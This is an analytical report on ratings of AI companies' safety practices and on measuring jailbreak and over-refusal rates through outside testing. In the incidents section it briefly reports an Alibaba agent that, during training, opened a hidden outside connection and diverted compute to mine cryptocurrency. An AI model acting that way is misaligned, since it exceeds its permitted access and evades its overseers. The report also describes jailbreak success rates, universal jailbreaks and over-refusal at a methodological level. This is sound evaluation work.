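In 2023, a group of 15 researchers scored AI companies against the 42 policies in the UK government's "Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety". The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, published the results, with Anthropic highest at 82%. SaferAI's score of 34% two years later doesn't mean that Anthropic's policies had become less than half as good, because the two ratings used different criteria. The UK's list collected practices that were then emerging around AI, while SaferAI's criteria describe what older and more dangerous industries do. The Cambridge group published its spreadsheet so that readers could enter different scores and see how the totals changed, which is a good way to show how much a percentage depends on who set the scale.

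SaferAI's choice of yardstick is defensible but not neutral. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) partly supports them. It describes frameworks as agile and well suited to advanced AI, but finds that they often don't state what counts as risk, why thresholds are set where they are, or how test results translate into likelihood and severity. One complication, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), is that most AI-specific risk management standards predate general-purpose models. The paper also warns that newer safety practices are often misaligned with established risk management and may even undermine it.

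Comparing AI developers with companies in other industries is probably fairest for governance. An AI developer's board can have a risk committee, but the developer can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a long record of past ones, as an aircraft maker can from crashes and near misses.

Ratings depend as much on what the graders read as on their criteria. SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, using a five-point scale. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's own account of them, reports that no company scored above 4, which would have counted as strong. The graders that year used everything a company had published, including system cards and research papers. They later used only frameworks, partly because a research paper may describe something a company did once and then dropped, and partly because large companies publish more. Anthropic therefore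 gets no credit for open-ended red teaming, a search for dangers nobody has predicted, which it described in a 2022 paper but not in its policy. Because the evidence changed, a company's rise or fall between the two rounds need not reflect any change in its policy, although Semafor called the 2024 round "the same analysis".

The same choice explains why ratings of Meta differ. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's site, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind. Stein-Perlman scored companies' practices on extreme risks, including practices outside their frameworks. SaferAI credits Meta's explicit commitments to threat modeling and to monitoring released models, and marks Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". A buyer would probably learn more from Stein-Perlman's broader assessment, but he stopped maintaining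 the site in September 2025, so its scores predate the policy changes of 2026.

Stelling and colleagues mention a 2024 proposal for grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria by Alaga and colleagues, who did not apply it to any company. eWeek mentions a separate UC Berkeley assessment of companies' risk management from April 2026. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index reuses SaferAI's indicators and includes the grading of frameworks in a much broader score.

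### Sixteen companies and their White House pledges

A company may make a promise to a government without publishing how it will keep it, so a grader has to look for evidence that the company has kept its word. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses 16 companies this way. Fifteen signed eight voluntary commitments in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments cover red teaming, sharing information about risks, securing model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI on society's greatest challenges.

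The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company got a point if they found a company document sufficient to show that it had kept that part of its promise. Two of them separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%, compared with 89.4% in the latest transparency index. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the pledges. For example, the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse. The researchers required a company to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection did.

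OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple was last with four points. In the published version, Wang and colleagues report an average score of 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the results. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

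The average score for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two points out of three, the highest score. Only Anthropic documented a programme for detecting threats from insiders. The results section gives the average as 22.9%, which can't be right, because these scores allow an average of at most 20.8%.

The evidence doesn't establish that 11 companies broke their promise to protect their weights, because they hadn't promised to publish how they would do so. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged a company to disclose anything publicly. A score of zero can mean that a company did nothing, that it said nothing, or that the searchers missed a page, since companies remove old documents and bury others deep in their websites.

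A zero is stronger evidence that a company lacks a safeguard when companies that have the safeguard usually disclose it. Suppose 80 out of 100 companies have it. If 90% of those 80 disclose it, eight stay silent, along with the 20 that don't have it, so a zero means "no safeguard" in 20 cases out of 28, or 71%. If only 20% disclose it, 64 stay silent along with the same 20, and the share falls to 24%. These figures are invented, but the study contains indicators near each extreme. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which helps to sell them, so silence on that subject would have been revealing. Silence about insider threats is much weaker evidence, because a company may reasonably not want insiders to know how it watches them.

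IBM was among the 11 developers that scored zero at the end of 2024, yet a year later it appears to have earned the transparency index's point for disclosing how it prevents theft of weights. Neither score shows whether IBM introduced new protections in 2025 or already had them and described them when asked.

Some companies also scored zero on promises that hardly applied to them. Wang and colleagues note that several signatories largely do not develop models and so have few weights to protect. Yet on the commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images, a company with no audio or image models received all four points by default. Apple, which does make such models, got nothing for that commitment, and its entire score was 13.3%, the same as those four points are worth. Leaving out inapplicable indicators and dividing by the number that remain would have avoided this.

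A point also doesn't always mean that a company's practices in an area are good overall. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although it also uses end-to-end encryption, which stops anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms. The researchers knew this, but they had decided to credit any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it.

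They also have a reasonable answer to the complaint that they punish silence. The companies made their promises publicly and got credit for them, so the public is entitled to ask for evidence. And at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, which suggests that others could disclose more without helping a thief. They propose that future commitments require companies to report, perhaps six months later, what they have done about each one. If the existing commitments had required this, a company that published no report would have broken its word, and a zero would have a much more definite meaning.

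SaferAI has less trouble with missing evidence because it grades the text of a policy, which is available in full. Missing evidence is still a problem for readers who use the grade to judge a company's practices. For that purpose, the grade will be too low for a company with strong internal rules and a short policy, and too high for one that makes detailed promises and ignores them.

### When a company withdraws a promise

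Developers sometimes change their safety policies while they are being assessed, and two frameworks changed during SaferAI's assessment. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders fuller versions of its publications. Its commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases also became something it "may" do. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example to double the 2020 to 2024 rate. Version 3.0 of its framework refers instead to "historical rates" and gives no figure. It also replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

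Stelling and colleagues say neither company gave a clear justification, though they allow that a company might simplify its public text while tightening its internal rules. The timing makes that charitable explanation harder to accept for xAI. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July, exceeded them on cyber tests. The final version of the framework, from August, omitted the thresholds. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI gave xAI 18% in July 2025 and gives the rewritten policy 16%, a small drop given that xAI removed a commitment to outside testing.

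The best-known withdrawal is Anthropic's. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pause training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. In it, Anthropic argues that AI is developing too fast for anyone to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which safeguards will then be enough. It therefore recommends that developers across the industry make a strong case that a model is safe, rather than meet fixed safety levels. The policy also contains what Anthropic calls "competitor-contingent commitments", which apply when it can be confident that other developers are following the same recommendations.

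Both arguments have some merit. A threshold chosen today may well measure the wrong thing in two years, and a company that pauses alone could fall behind less careful rivals without making anyone safer. The Frontier Model Forum has made a similar point about fixed thresholds. But Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, which makes it hard for an outsider to judge whether the case for a model is strong enough. Under the old policy, a critic could in principle have pointed to a missing safeguard and asked why training continued.

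The critics worry mainly about the industry as a whole. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes even the leaders as "retreating from prior commitments" and recommends that Anthropic reverse a change it made in version 3.0. If each company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do, one company lowering its standard gives the others a reason to lower theirs, even if none of them has decided that the lower standard is safe.

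Anthropic's old pledge was also less firm than its reputation suggested. Version 2.2 already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Such exceptions are common. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies will probably abandon their current plans to protect model weights because strong security is costly, and that their policies openly allow this. A careful reader of these policies could have rated the promises fairly low before anyone withdrew them.

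SaferAI gave Anthropic's pledge 50% on the criterion about halting development, which carries 3.25% of the total weight. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge, Anthropic's most famous promise. If the new version scored zero on this criterion and the same elsewhere, Anthropic would lose about 1.6 of its 34 points, a change that a reader who followed only the totals would hardly notice.

A heavier penalty for withdrawing a promise would be a mistake, however. It would rank a company that made a promise and dropped it below one that never promised anything, and companies would learn to promise nothing. It seems better to score the current text on its merits and print the old score beside it, with the date of the change and the company's reasons. The entry should also list any model that the company was about to release, or had just released, when it rewrote the policy. xAI's change would stand out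 on such a record, and so would Anthropic's long explanation of its own. The explanation shouldn't earn back the lost points, because nobody can hold a company to an explanation.

### Why grade policies at all

The value of grading these policies is open to question, because companies can rewrite them at will and good wording can score as highly as a good safeguard. The best argument for grading them is that nobody can audit a vague policy. If a company promises to keep risk "acceptable" without defining the word, even an auditor with full access to its offices can't tell whether it has kept the promise. SaferAI's chief executive, Siméon Campos, told Semafor that the companies initially weren't even writing their plans down, and that doing so was a big step for many of them.

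The wording also has legal consequences. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million for violating it. A company can hardly violate its framework by not doing something it said it "may" do, so the law gives companies some reason to write less definite policies. A public grade that rewards "we will" over "we may" gives them a reason to be more definite. That incentive is probably weak, given that the median score is 18%, but few other outside pressures reward a company for being specific.

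A specific policy would also make test results more useful. Gray Swan measured a 2.9% jailbreak rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on biological misuse. If OpenAI had promised to keep that rate below 1% on an agreed test, the result would show a broken commitment. None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI graded contains such a limit, so testers have no promise to compare the figure with.

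## Combining documents, surveys and benchmarks into a grade: the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index about twice a year. It gives a panel of experts a file on each company and asks them for letter grades. The file contains documents, survey answers, news reports and benchmark results, and is much broader than the evidence SaferAI or the transparency index's researchers use. In the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, Anthropic came first with a C+ and the French company Mistral came last with an F.

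### How a company gets its grade

The edition covers nine companies. The institute chose them partly for their models' rank on Arena, a public leaderboard, on 11 April 2026, and partly for their continued investment in advanced models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek kept its place although it had no model in the top ten at the time of selection.

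Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, most of it published by the companies. To fill gaps, they emailed the companies a 35-question survey on 20 April. Nearly half the questions were about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (the Beijing company that makes the GLM models) answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

The survey can produce information that outsiders would struggle to find. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the company had deployed the model broadly to its own staff. The Future of Life Institute cites this as a weakness because it leaves the risks of that internal period largely unexamined. A company that left the question blank gave the reviewers less to criticise. The institute also calls OpenAI the only company to disclose this timing, although its grading sheet records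 that Meta's outside tests finished before broad internal deployment.

Staff then sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. An indicator in this index is a heading for facts about each company and carries no points. The seven reviewers, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, received the sheets on 3 June. Each reviewer graded the domains that matched their expertise, giving every company one letter per domain, and decided how much each indicator should count.

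A short description of each grade helps keep the reviewers consistent. In the Risk Assessment domain, for instance, a B means robust assessments with limited external review, a C means partial assessments with little external input, and an F means no credible assessment. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators or ten.

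### What the 37 indicators are made of

The indicators can be grouped by the kind of evidence a reviewer sees under each heading.

| Kind of evidence | Indicators | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results | HELM Safety, AIR-Bench, TrustLLM, Center for AI Safety dashboard | 4 |
| Record of conduct | Safety incidents, military use, treatment of whistleblowers, lobbying on AI safety law | 4 |
| Text of policies and plans | Four on safety frameworks, two on whistleblowing policies, one on strategy for existential risk | 7 |
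| Signatures and submissions | EU code of practice, Seoul commitments, G7 report, the institute's survey, a statement on superintelligence | 5 |
| Accounts of what companies do | Dangerous-capability tests, outside testing, bug bounties, watermarking, privacy, internal monitoring, safety research and others | 17 |

Some of the boundaries are debatable. A few of the 17 indicators in the last row rest on more than a company's word, since anyone can check whether DeepSeek's weights are available to download or whether Anthropic has published a piece of research. Most of the 17 rest only on the company's word. For example, a reviewer who wants to know how hard a developer's testers tried to draw out a dangerous capability has to read the developer's system card.

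Because the reviewers set their own weights, nobody can calculate exactly how much the benchmarks count. If every reviewer had weighted the indicators in each domain equally, the four benchmark suites would have made up four ninths of the Current Harms domain, or 7.4% of the overall score. The five signatures and submissions would have made up half of the Information Sharing domain, or 8.3% of the overall score. Even if the reviewers had counted only the benchmarks in Current Harms, test results would have determined only a sixth of a company's score.

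Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have no published safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute reports that such companies also got a small increase in the Safety Frameworks domain for signing safety commitments. One reviewer dismissed those signatures as "generic and used only as a reference". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams, while DeepSeek and Mistral got an F.

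### Reworking the arithmetic

The institute publishes a letter grade for each domain and both a letter grade and a number for the overall result. The next-to-last column below averages the six domain grades on the US grade-point scale the institute uses, where B is 3.0, B- is 2.7, C+ is 2.3, and so on down to 0.7 for D- and 0 for F.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Average of letters | Published score and grade |
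|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 | 0.65 (F) |
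| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 | 0.33 (F) |

Anthropic's letter grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The two differ because the institute averages the numerical domain scores rather than the letters, and each letter covers a range of scores. OpenAI can therefore lead the Risk Assessment domain with the same C+ as Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

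The institute seems to round down when it converts scores to letters. For all nine companies, the published score is higher than the average of the letters, whereas the errors would tend to cancel out if each score got its nearest letter. The overall grades fit this too. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- than to a C+, and xAI's 0.65 is closer to a D- than to an F, but both companies got the lower grade.

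Rounding down is a legitimate choice, but it means that small differences in grading could change some of the headlines. The Future of Life Institute stresses that no company scored above a C+, and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given Anthropic a B instead of a C, its domain score would have risen by 0.25 and its overall score by about 0.04, just about enough for a B-.

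OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, as its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28. The institute's report lists the new grade as C in the scorecard but as C+ in a sentence above it. Axios reported the C, which is the result of rounding down.

Letter grades are least precise at the bottom of the scale, where an F covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7. Z.ai's letters average less than Alibaba Cloud's, yet its published score is 0.01 higher, so at least one of its three Fs must stand for a score above 0. The 0.01 gap is too small to be a meaningful difference between the two companies.

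### The domain that contains the tests

The institute describes Current Harms as covering demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes. On this domain alone, Anthropic still leads, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both rank above Meta, which is fourth overall. Meta stays ahead of them in the overall ranking because five other domains outweigh Current Harms. Based on the letter grades, Current Harms would have to count for about 39% of the total before Alibaba Cloud passed Meta, and about 44% before Z.ai did.

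Meta has no test results in this edition. The grading sheets mark its model, Muse Spark, as "Not available" on all four benchmark suites, so its D- is based on the other five indicators: protection of safeguards when others retrain the model, watermarking, privacy, incidents and military use. The grade therefore doesn't show that Meta did worse in tests than in documents.

Reviewers described Meta as "notorious for kids' safety issues" and pointed to a New Mexico case in which a jury found the company liable for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and for endangering children. The verdict led to $375 million in penalties, but it doesn't show how Muse Spark responds to a dangerous request. Reviewers also had evidence more closely related to AI, including allegations in court filings that Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to romantic chatbot companions. Meta disputes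 this.

For the other eight companies, staff copied results from four public sources in May 2026. Stanford's HELM Safety combines five tests, including ones for social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. AIR-Bench measures how often a model appropriately refuses requests, using 5,694 tests based on regulations and company policies. TrustLLM covers six qualities, such as truthfulness, fairness and privacy. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard averages six tests, including whether a model lies under pressure and how it handles hazardous virology questions. Lower scores are better on the dashboard, and higher scores are better on the other three. The ranks in the table average each company's position on the four sources, with ties sharing a position.

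| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | Average rank among eight | Current Harms grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | 2.1 | B- |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | 2.4 | C |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | 2.9 | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | 3.6 | C- |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | 5.0 | F |
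| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | 5.8 | C |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | 6.3 | D- |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | 8.0 | F |
| Meta | – | – | – | – | – | D- |

The Future of Life Institute calls benchmark performance the clearest dividing line in the domain. That is true at the extremes, where Anthropic and OpenAI do well and Mistral comes last on every benchmark, but not in the middle. Google DeepMind and xAI have identical published results on three suites and xAI does better on the fourth, yet Google DeepMind got a C and xAI an F. The reviewers must have based that difference on other evidence.

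For xAI, that evidence was probably mainly the sexualised images that its Grok model produced, and few readers would object to an F on the facts. The grading sheet cites researchers who found that Grok had created about 3 million such images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. xAI first blamed its users and later announced technical restrictions, but investigators found that people could still make the images in the separate Grok app.

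The reviewers saw the benchmark results alongside the other evidence in the domain and chose their own weights, with no formula for converting the results into letter grades. A reader can therefore check whether a grade looks reasonable but can't recalculate it. Several reviewers remarked that deployed products cause serious harm despite strong benchmark scores, and the panel treated passing the benchmarks as "basic functionality".

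### Problems in the benchmark tables

Some of the numbers given to the reviewers look wrong. On HELM Safety's social bias test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly zero, while OpenAI's model scored 0.96. Gemini's five HELM Safety results average 0.70, but the published average is 0.87, which matches the average without the zero. On AIR-Bench, Gemini's published average is 0.77, although its four category scores range from 0.81 to 0.85 and an average can't be lower than every score in it.

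Both published averages equal xAI's, so a copying error is another possible explanation. Replacing them with averages of the listed parts would not change the companies' order by average rank, but a reviewer who looked only at HELM Safety would have seen Google in joint fourth place instead of seventh.

Alibaba Cloud's average on the Center for AI Safety dashboard covers only five of the six tests. The missing test measures how well AI agents resist attacks, and lower scores are better. OpenAI had the best score, 41.5, while DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI each scored about 90. If Alibaba Cloud had scored 75.8 on it, as Z.ai did, its average would have been about 59.6 instead of 56.3.

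A single average can hide large differences between tests, as the virology results show. The institute defines the measure as the rate at which models refuse hazardous questions, but the table treats lower scores as better, so the figures must be the share of questions that models did not refuse. On that reading, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to refuse 42.3% of the questions, Grok 4.3 43.9%, GPT-5.5 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 99.5%. xAI comes close to Anthropic, while OpenAI, which is second on the dashboard overall, does far worse than either. For a reader interested in biological misuse, this row is much more useful than the Current Harms grade.

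Much of what the suites measure is also unrelated to safeguards against misuse. The dashboard includes a test of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and TrustLLM counts truthfulness as one of its six qualities. TrustLLM does little to distinguish the companies, since seven of the eight score between 0.57 and 0.62.

The evidence for one company may also describe several models. For xAI, the benchmark tables cover Grok 4.3, the sheets on watermarking and privacy cover Grok 4.2, and the Risk Assessment sheets cover Grok 4.1.

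### Incidents as evidence

The incident indicator includes evidence that companies would rather not publish, but what it shows varies greatly. Mistral's entry is about hackers who stole 450 code repositories from the company. Anthropic's includes an espionage campaign that misused Claude, which Anthropic itself detected and disclosed. It also includes reports that Claude may have been involved in targeting a school in Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied Claude's involvement, and a US military investigation was still under way when the institute compiled the sheets. OpenAI's and Google's entries rely heavily on allegations in lawsuits over deaths and self-harm.

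Companies also differ in how likely their incidents are to appear in the sheets. Z.ai's only entry is a Chinese agency's finding that its chatbot collected more data than users had authorised. Z.ai may well have caused less harm than OpenAI, but it may also have fewer users, or users in places where journalists and lawyers bring fewer cases to light, and the sheets don't adjust for either. Alibaba Cloud's entry comes from its own research paper, which reported that one of its AI agents, during training, opened a hidden connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Reviewers credited the company with having "properly addressed it", so reporting a failure doesn't necessarily count against a developer.

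The same sheet appears to contain a mistake in Alibaba Cloud's favour. Alibaba Cloud's entry includes survey answers about emergency response, such as a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, but the company didn't return the survey. The answers may belong to Z.ai, which returned the survey and whose incident-response infrastructure the panel praises. Nobody outside the panel can tell whether the entry affected either company's grade.

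### What the institute cannot check

The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. A false claim in a system card would raise a company's grade unless a journalist or whistleblower exposed it or a reviewer already knew it was false. The Institute also says it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor safety practice, because companies control what they disclose.

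The index almost entirely omits one important safeguard, the protection of model weights from theft. The institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on this because they rarely publish the information. It looks instead at how they assess cybersecurity risks from their models, but a developer could have excellent tests of whether its model can hack other people's systems and still leave its own weights easy to steal.

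The institute also agrees with a reviewer that Current Harms is "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". Benchmarks and documented incidents miss effects such as users' growing dependence on chatbots, the concentration of power and environmental damage. The institute recommends treating benchmark performance as a floor. That may still overrate benchmarks, since xAI's results poorly predicted the harm its image generator caused.

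### Expert discretion and hidden disagreement

There are good reasons to let experts choose the weights. Under a fixed formula, a company can score well by meeting the literal wording of the criteria, whereas an expert can recognise an empty policy or decide that one grave incident outweighs four good test results. Developers also find it harder to tailor a document to a rubric if they don't know what the reviewers will emphasise.

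Because the experts have discretion, they may be grading different things. One may treat Current Harms as mainly about benchmarks and another as mainly about deaths and lawsuits. Reviewers also differed over companies with little evidence on whistleblowing. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that expert discretion is in tension with consistency, and that panellists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments.

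Because individual grades are confidential, readers can't easily tell how much the reviewers agreed. A domain grade of C could mean that every reviewer chose C, or that half chose A and half chose F. Confidentiality may help reviewers grade frankly, especially if they work in the same small field as the people they grade. But the institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming the reviewers, so that readers would know which differences between companies the panel agreed on.

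### A grader that also campaigns

The Future of Life Institute takes public positions on the industry it grades. Its home page carries the slogan "Fighting for a human future", lists the index beside a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" and invites visitors to take action. Some indicators reflect this advocacy. The Information Sharing domain covers whether a company answered the institute's survey, how it engages with proposed AI safety laws, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable.

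Taking part in a survey is at least a form of disclosure. Endorsing the statement is a less defensible measure of safety practice, because a company could sign it without having any safeguards, or have excellent ones and disagree with a prohibition. With equal weights, the two indicators would make up 3.3% of the overall score. The grades don't suggest that answering the survey helped much. Z.ai answered and got a D for Information Sharing, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which didn't answer.

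In its defence, the Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, applied the same search protocols to every company and left the scoring to the reviewers. It also publishes the grading sheets and survey answers, so critics can look for omissions. These measures are a substantial protection against the institute singling out a company for punishment. They protect less against bias from an outlook that the institute and its reviewers share, since the institute chooses both the indicators and the reviewers. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, an organisation that advocates for AI regulation. Another, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment that the institute published with the grades.

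A sceptical reader could therefore discount the Existential Safety domain, where no company got above a D+ and where the grade depends most on how likely the reviewer thinks a catastrophe is. The evidence on incidents and outside testing is still useful to someone who rejects the institute's politics.

### Four editions since 2024

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its AI Safety Index in November 2024, covering six companies, and the second in July 2025. The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) covered eight companies with 35 indicators. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five companies had taken part in the survey for the first time. The Summer 2026 edition also had five respondents, but xAI did not respond, for the first time since the first edition.

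The Summer 2026 edition added Mistral to the companies graded, Trager to the panel, and the indicators on incidents and military use to the Current Harms domain. The new indicators make changes in that domain's grades hard to interpret. Anthropic's grade there rose from a C+ to a B-, although reviewers criticised its military work, and Z.ai's rose from a D to a C-. The institute keeps most indicators stable so that readers can follow companies over time, but it also grades newer models in each edition.

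Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and its overall score went from 1.10 to 1.32. It rose because its grades improved for Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks, Governance and Information Sharing, even though its grade for Current Harms fell from a D+ to a D-. Meta had published a fuller safety framework, carried out more evaluations and answered the survey. These changes may reflect real improvements, but the later edition contains no benchmark result that shows whether Meta's model became safer.

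xAI's drop from fourth to seventh looks dramatic partly because the lower places had been so close. According to the winter scores from the Future of Life Institute, only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth. The fall in xAI's own score, from 1.17 to 0.65, is better evidence of a decline than its change of rank. Anthropic hardly moved, from 2.67 to 2.66, even though its grade for Risk Assessment fell from a B to a C+.

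On 2 December 2026, exactly a year after the winter edition came out, the institute's home page still listed the Summer 2026 edition among its recent projects. The day before, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) had introduced a similarly named index based only on tests of models. It scores how well they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

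## Testing safeguards from outside

Anyone with an account can test some of a developer's safeguards by sending its model requests that it should refuse. This doesn't require the developer's cooperation or trust in its documents. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour a safeguard should prevent. The rate depends heavily on the test setup, so two careful testers can get very different figures for the same model.

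### Setting up a test

Nobody can test whether a chatbot is "safe" in general, so a tester first has to name a harm, a user and a product version. For example, a tester can check whether the paid app, on a given date, gives a person without scientific training usable help with a biological weapon. The choice of harm alone can change the result. Xander Davies leads the red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *State of Jailbreaks*, he describes a model whose safeguards his team broke in about five hours for biological misuse and in about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

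The product version matters because developers don't put the same safeguards on every version. A filter that runs in a chatbot app may be missing from the interface that other companies use to build on the model. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that interfaces without some safeguard components may have extra vulnerabilities.

The tester then chooses the prompts, which should include harmless ones to catch a model that refuses too much. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes a benchmark that pairs each of about 1,010 harmful prompts written by experts with a corresponding harmless one. Each model gets a risk score on the harmful prompts and an over-refusal score on the harmless ones. A model that does well on risk but badly on over-refusal would turn away legitimate users, such as toxicologists, along with malicious ones.

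The tester should also decide in advance how much effort to allow, including the number of attempts, the time and the attackers' skill. FAR.AI's tests from July 2026 suggest how much skill matters. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* reports that software combining known techniques at random produced 1,000 attacks on xAI's Grok 4.5. Of these, 63 (6.3%) were universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain. When experts guided the attacks, 385 of 500 (77%) were universal jailbreaks. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 1.8% to 46%. Each model had the same safeguards against both kinds of attack.

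Large tests then use software to judge the answers, and its methods can be crude. Stanford AIMS's version of *OR-Bench*, a benchmark for over-refusal, uses a program that looks for typical refusal phrases, so it would presumably count a polite but useless reply as an answer. Other benchmarks use a second AI model as the judge.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a low failure rate. Suppose a safeguard fails in 1% of attempts, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 2% of the safe answers. The measured rate will be almost 3%, and about two thirds of the reported failures will be mistakes. A tester can correct for this by having people read all the reported failures and a sample of the refusals. For biology or chemistry, these readers need expertise because, as AISI cautions, a model's compliance doesn't show whether its information is accurate or whether a novice could use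 it.

A full report gives both the attack success rate, with its uncertainty, and the share of harmless requests that the product wrongly refuses. If 6 out of 300 attempts succeed, the attack success rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9% to 4.3%. If 12 out of 300 succeed against a rival product, its rate is twice as high, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What a clean result allows

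Suppose that none of the 300 attempts succeeds. The measured rate is 0%, but the true rate could be higher, because a safeguard that rarely fails will often pass a short test. The usual upper bound is the true rate *p* at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 300 attempts. If the attempts are independent, that chance is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>, which equals 0.05 when *p* is just under 1%. For *n* attempts, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

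If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of succeeding at least once. A developer could truthfully report no failures in 300 attempts for a safeguard that an attacker who kept trying would probably get past. To be 95% confident that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, a tester would need about 5,800 attempts without a failure.

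Repeating attacks made a large difference in AISI's early tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that four models gave harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases when the researchers made the same attacks five times in a row.

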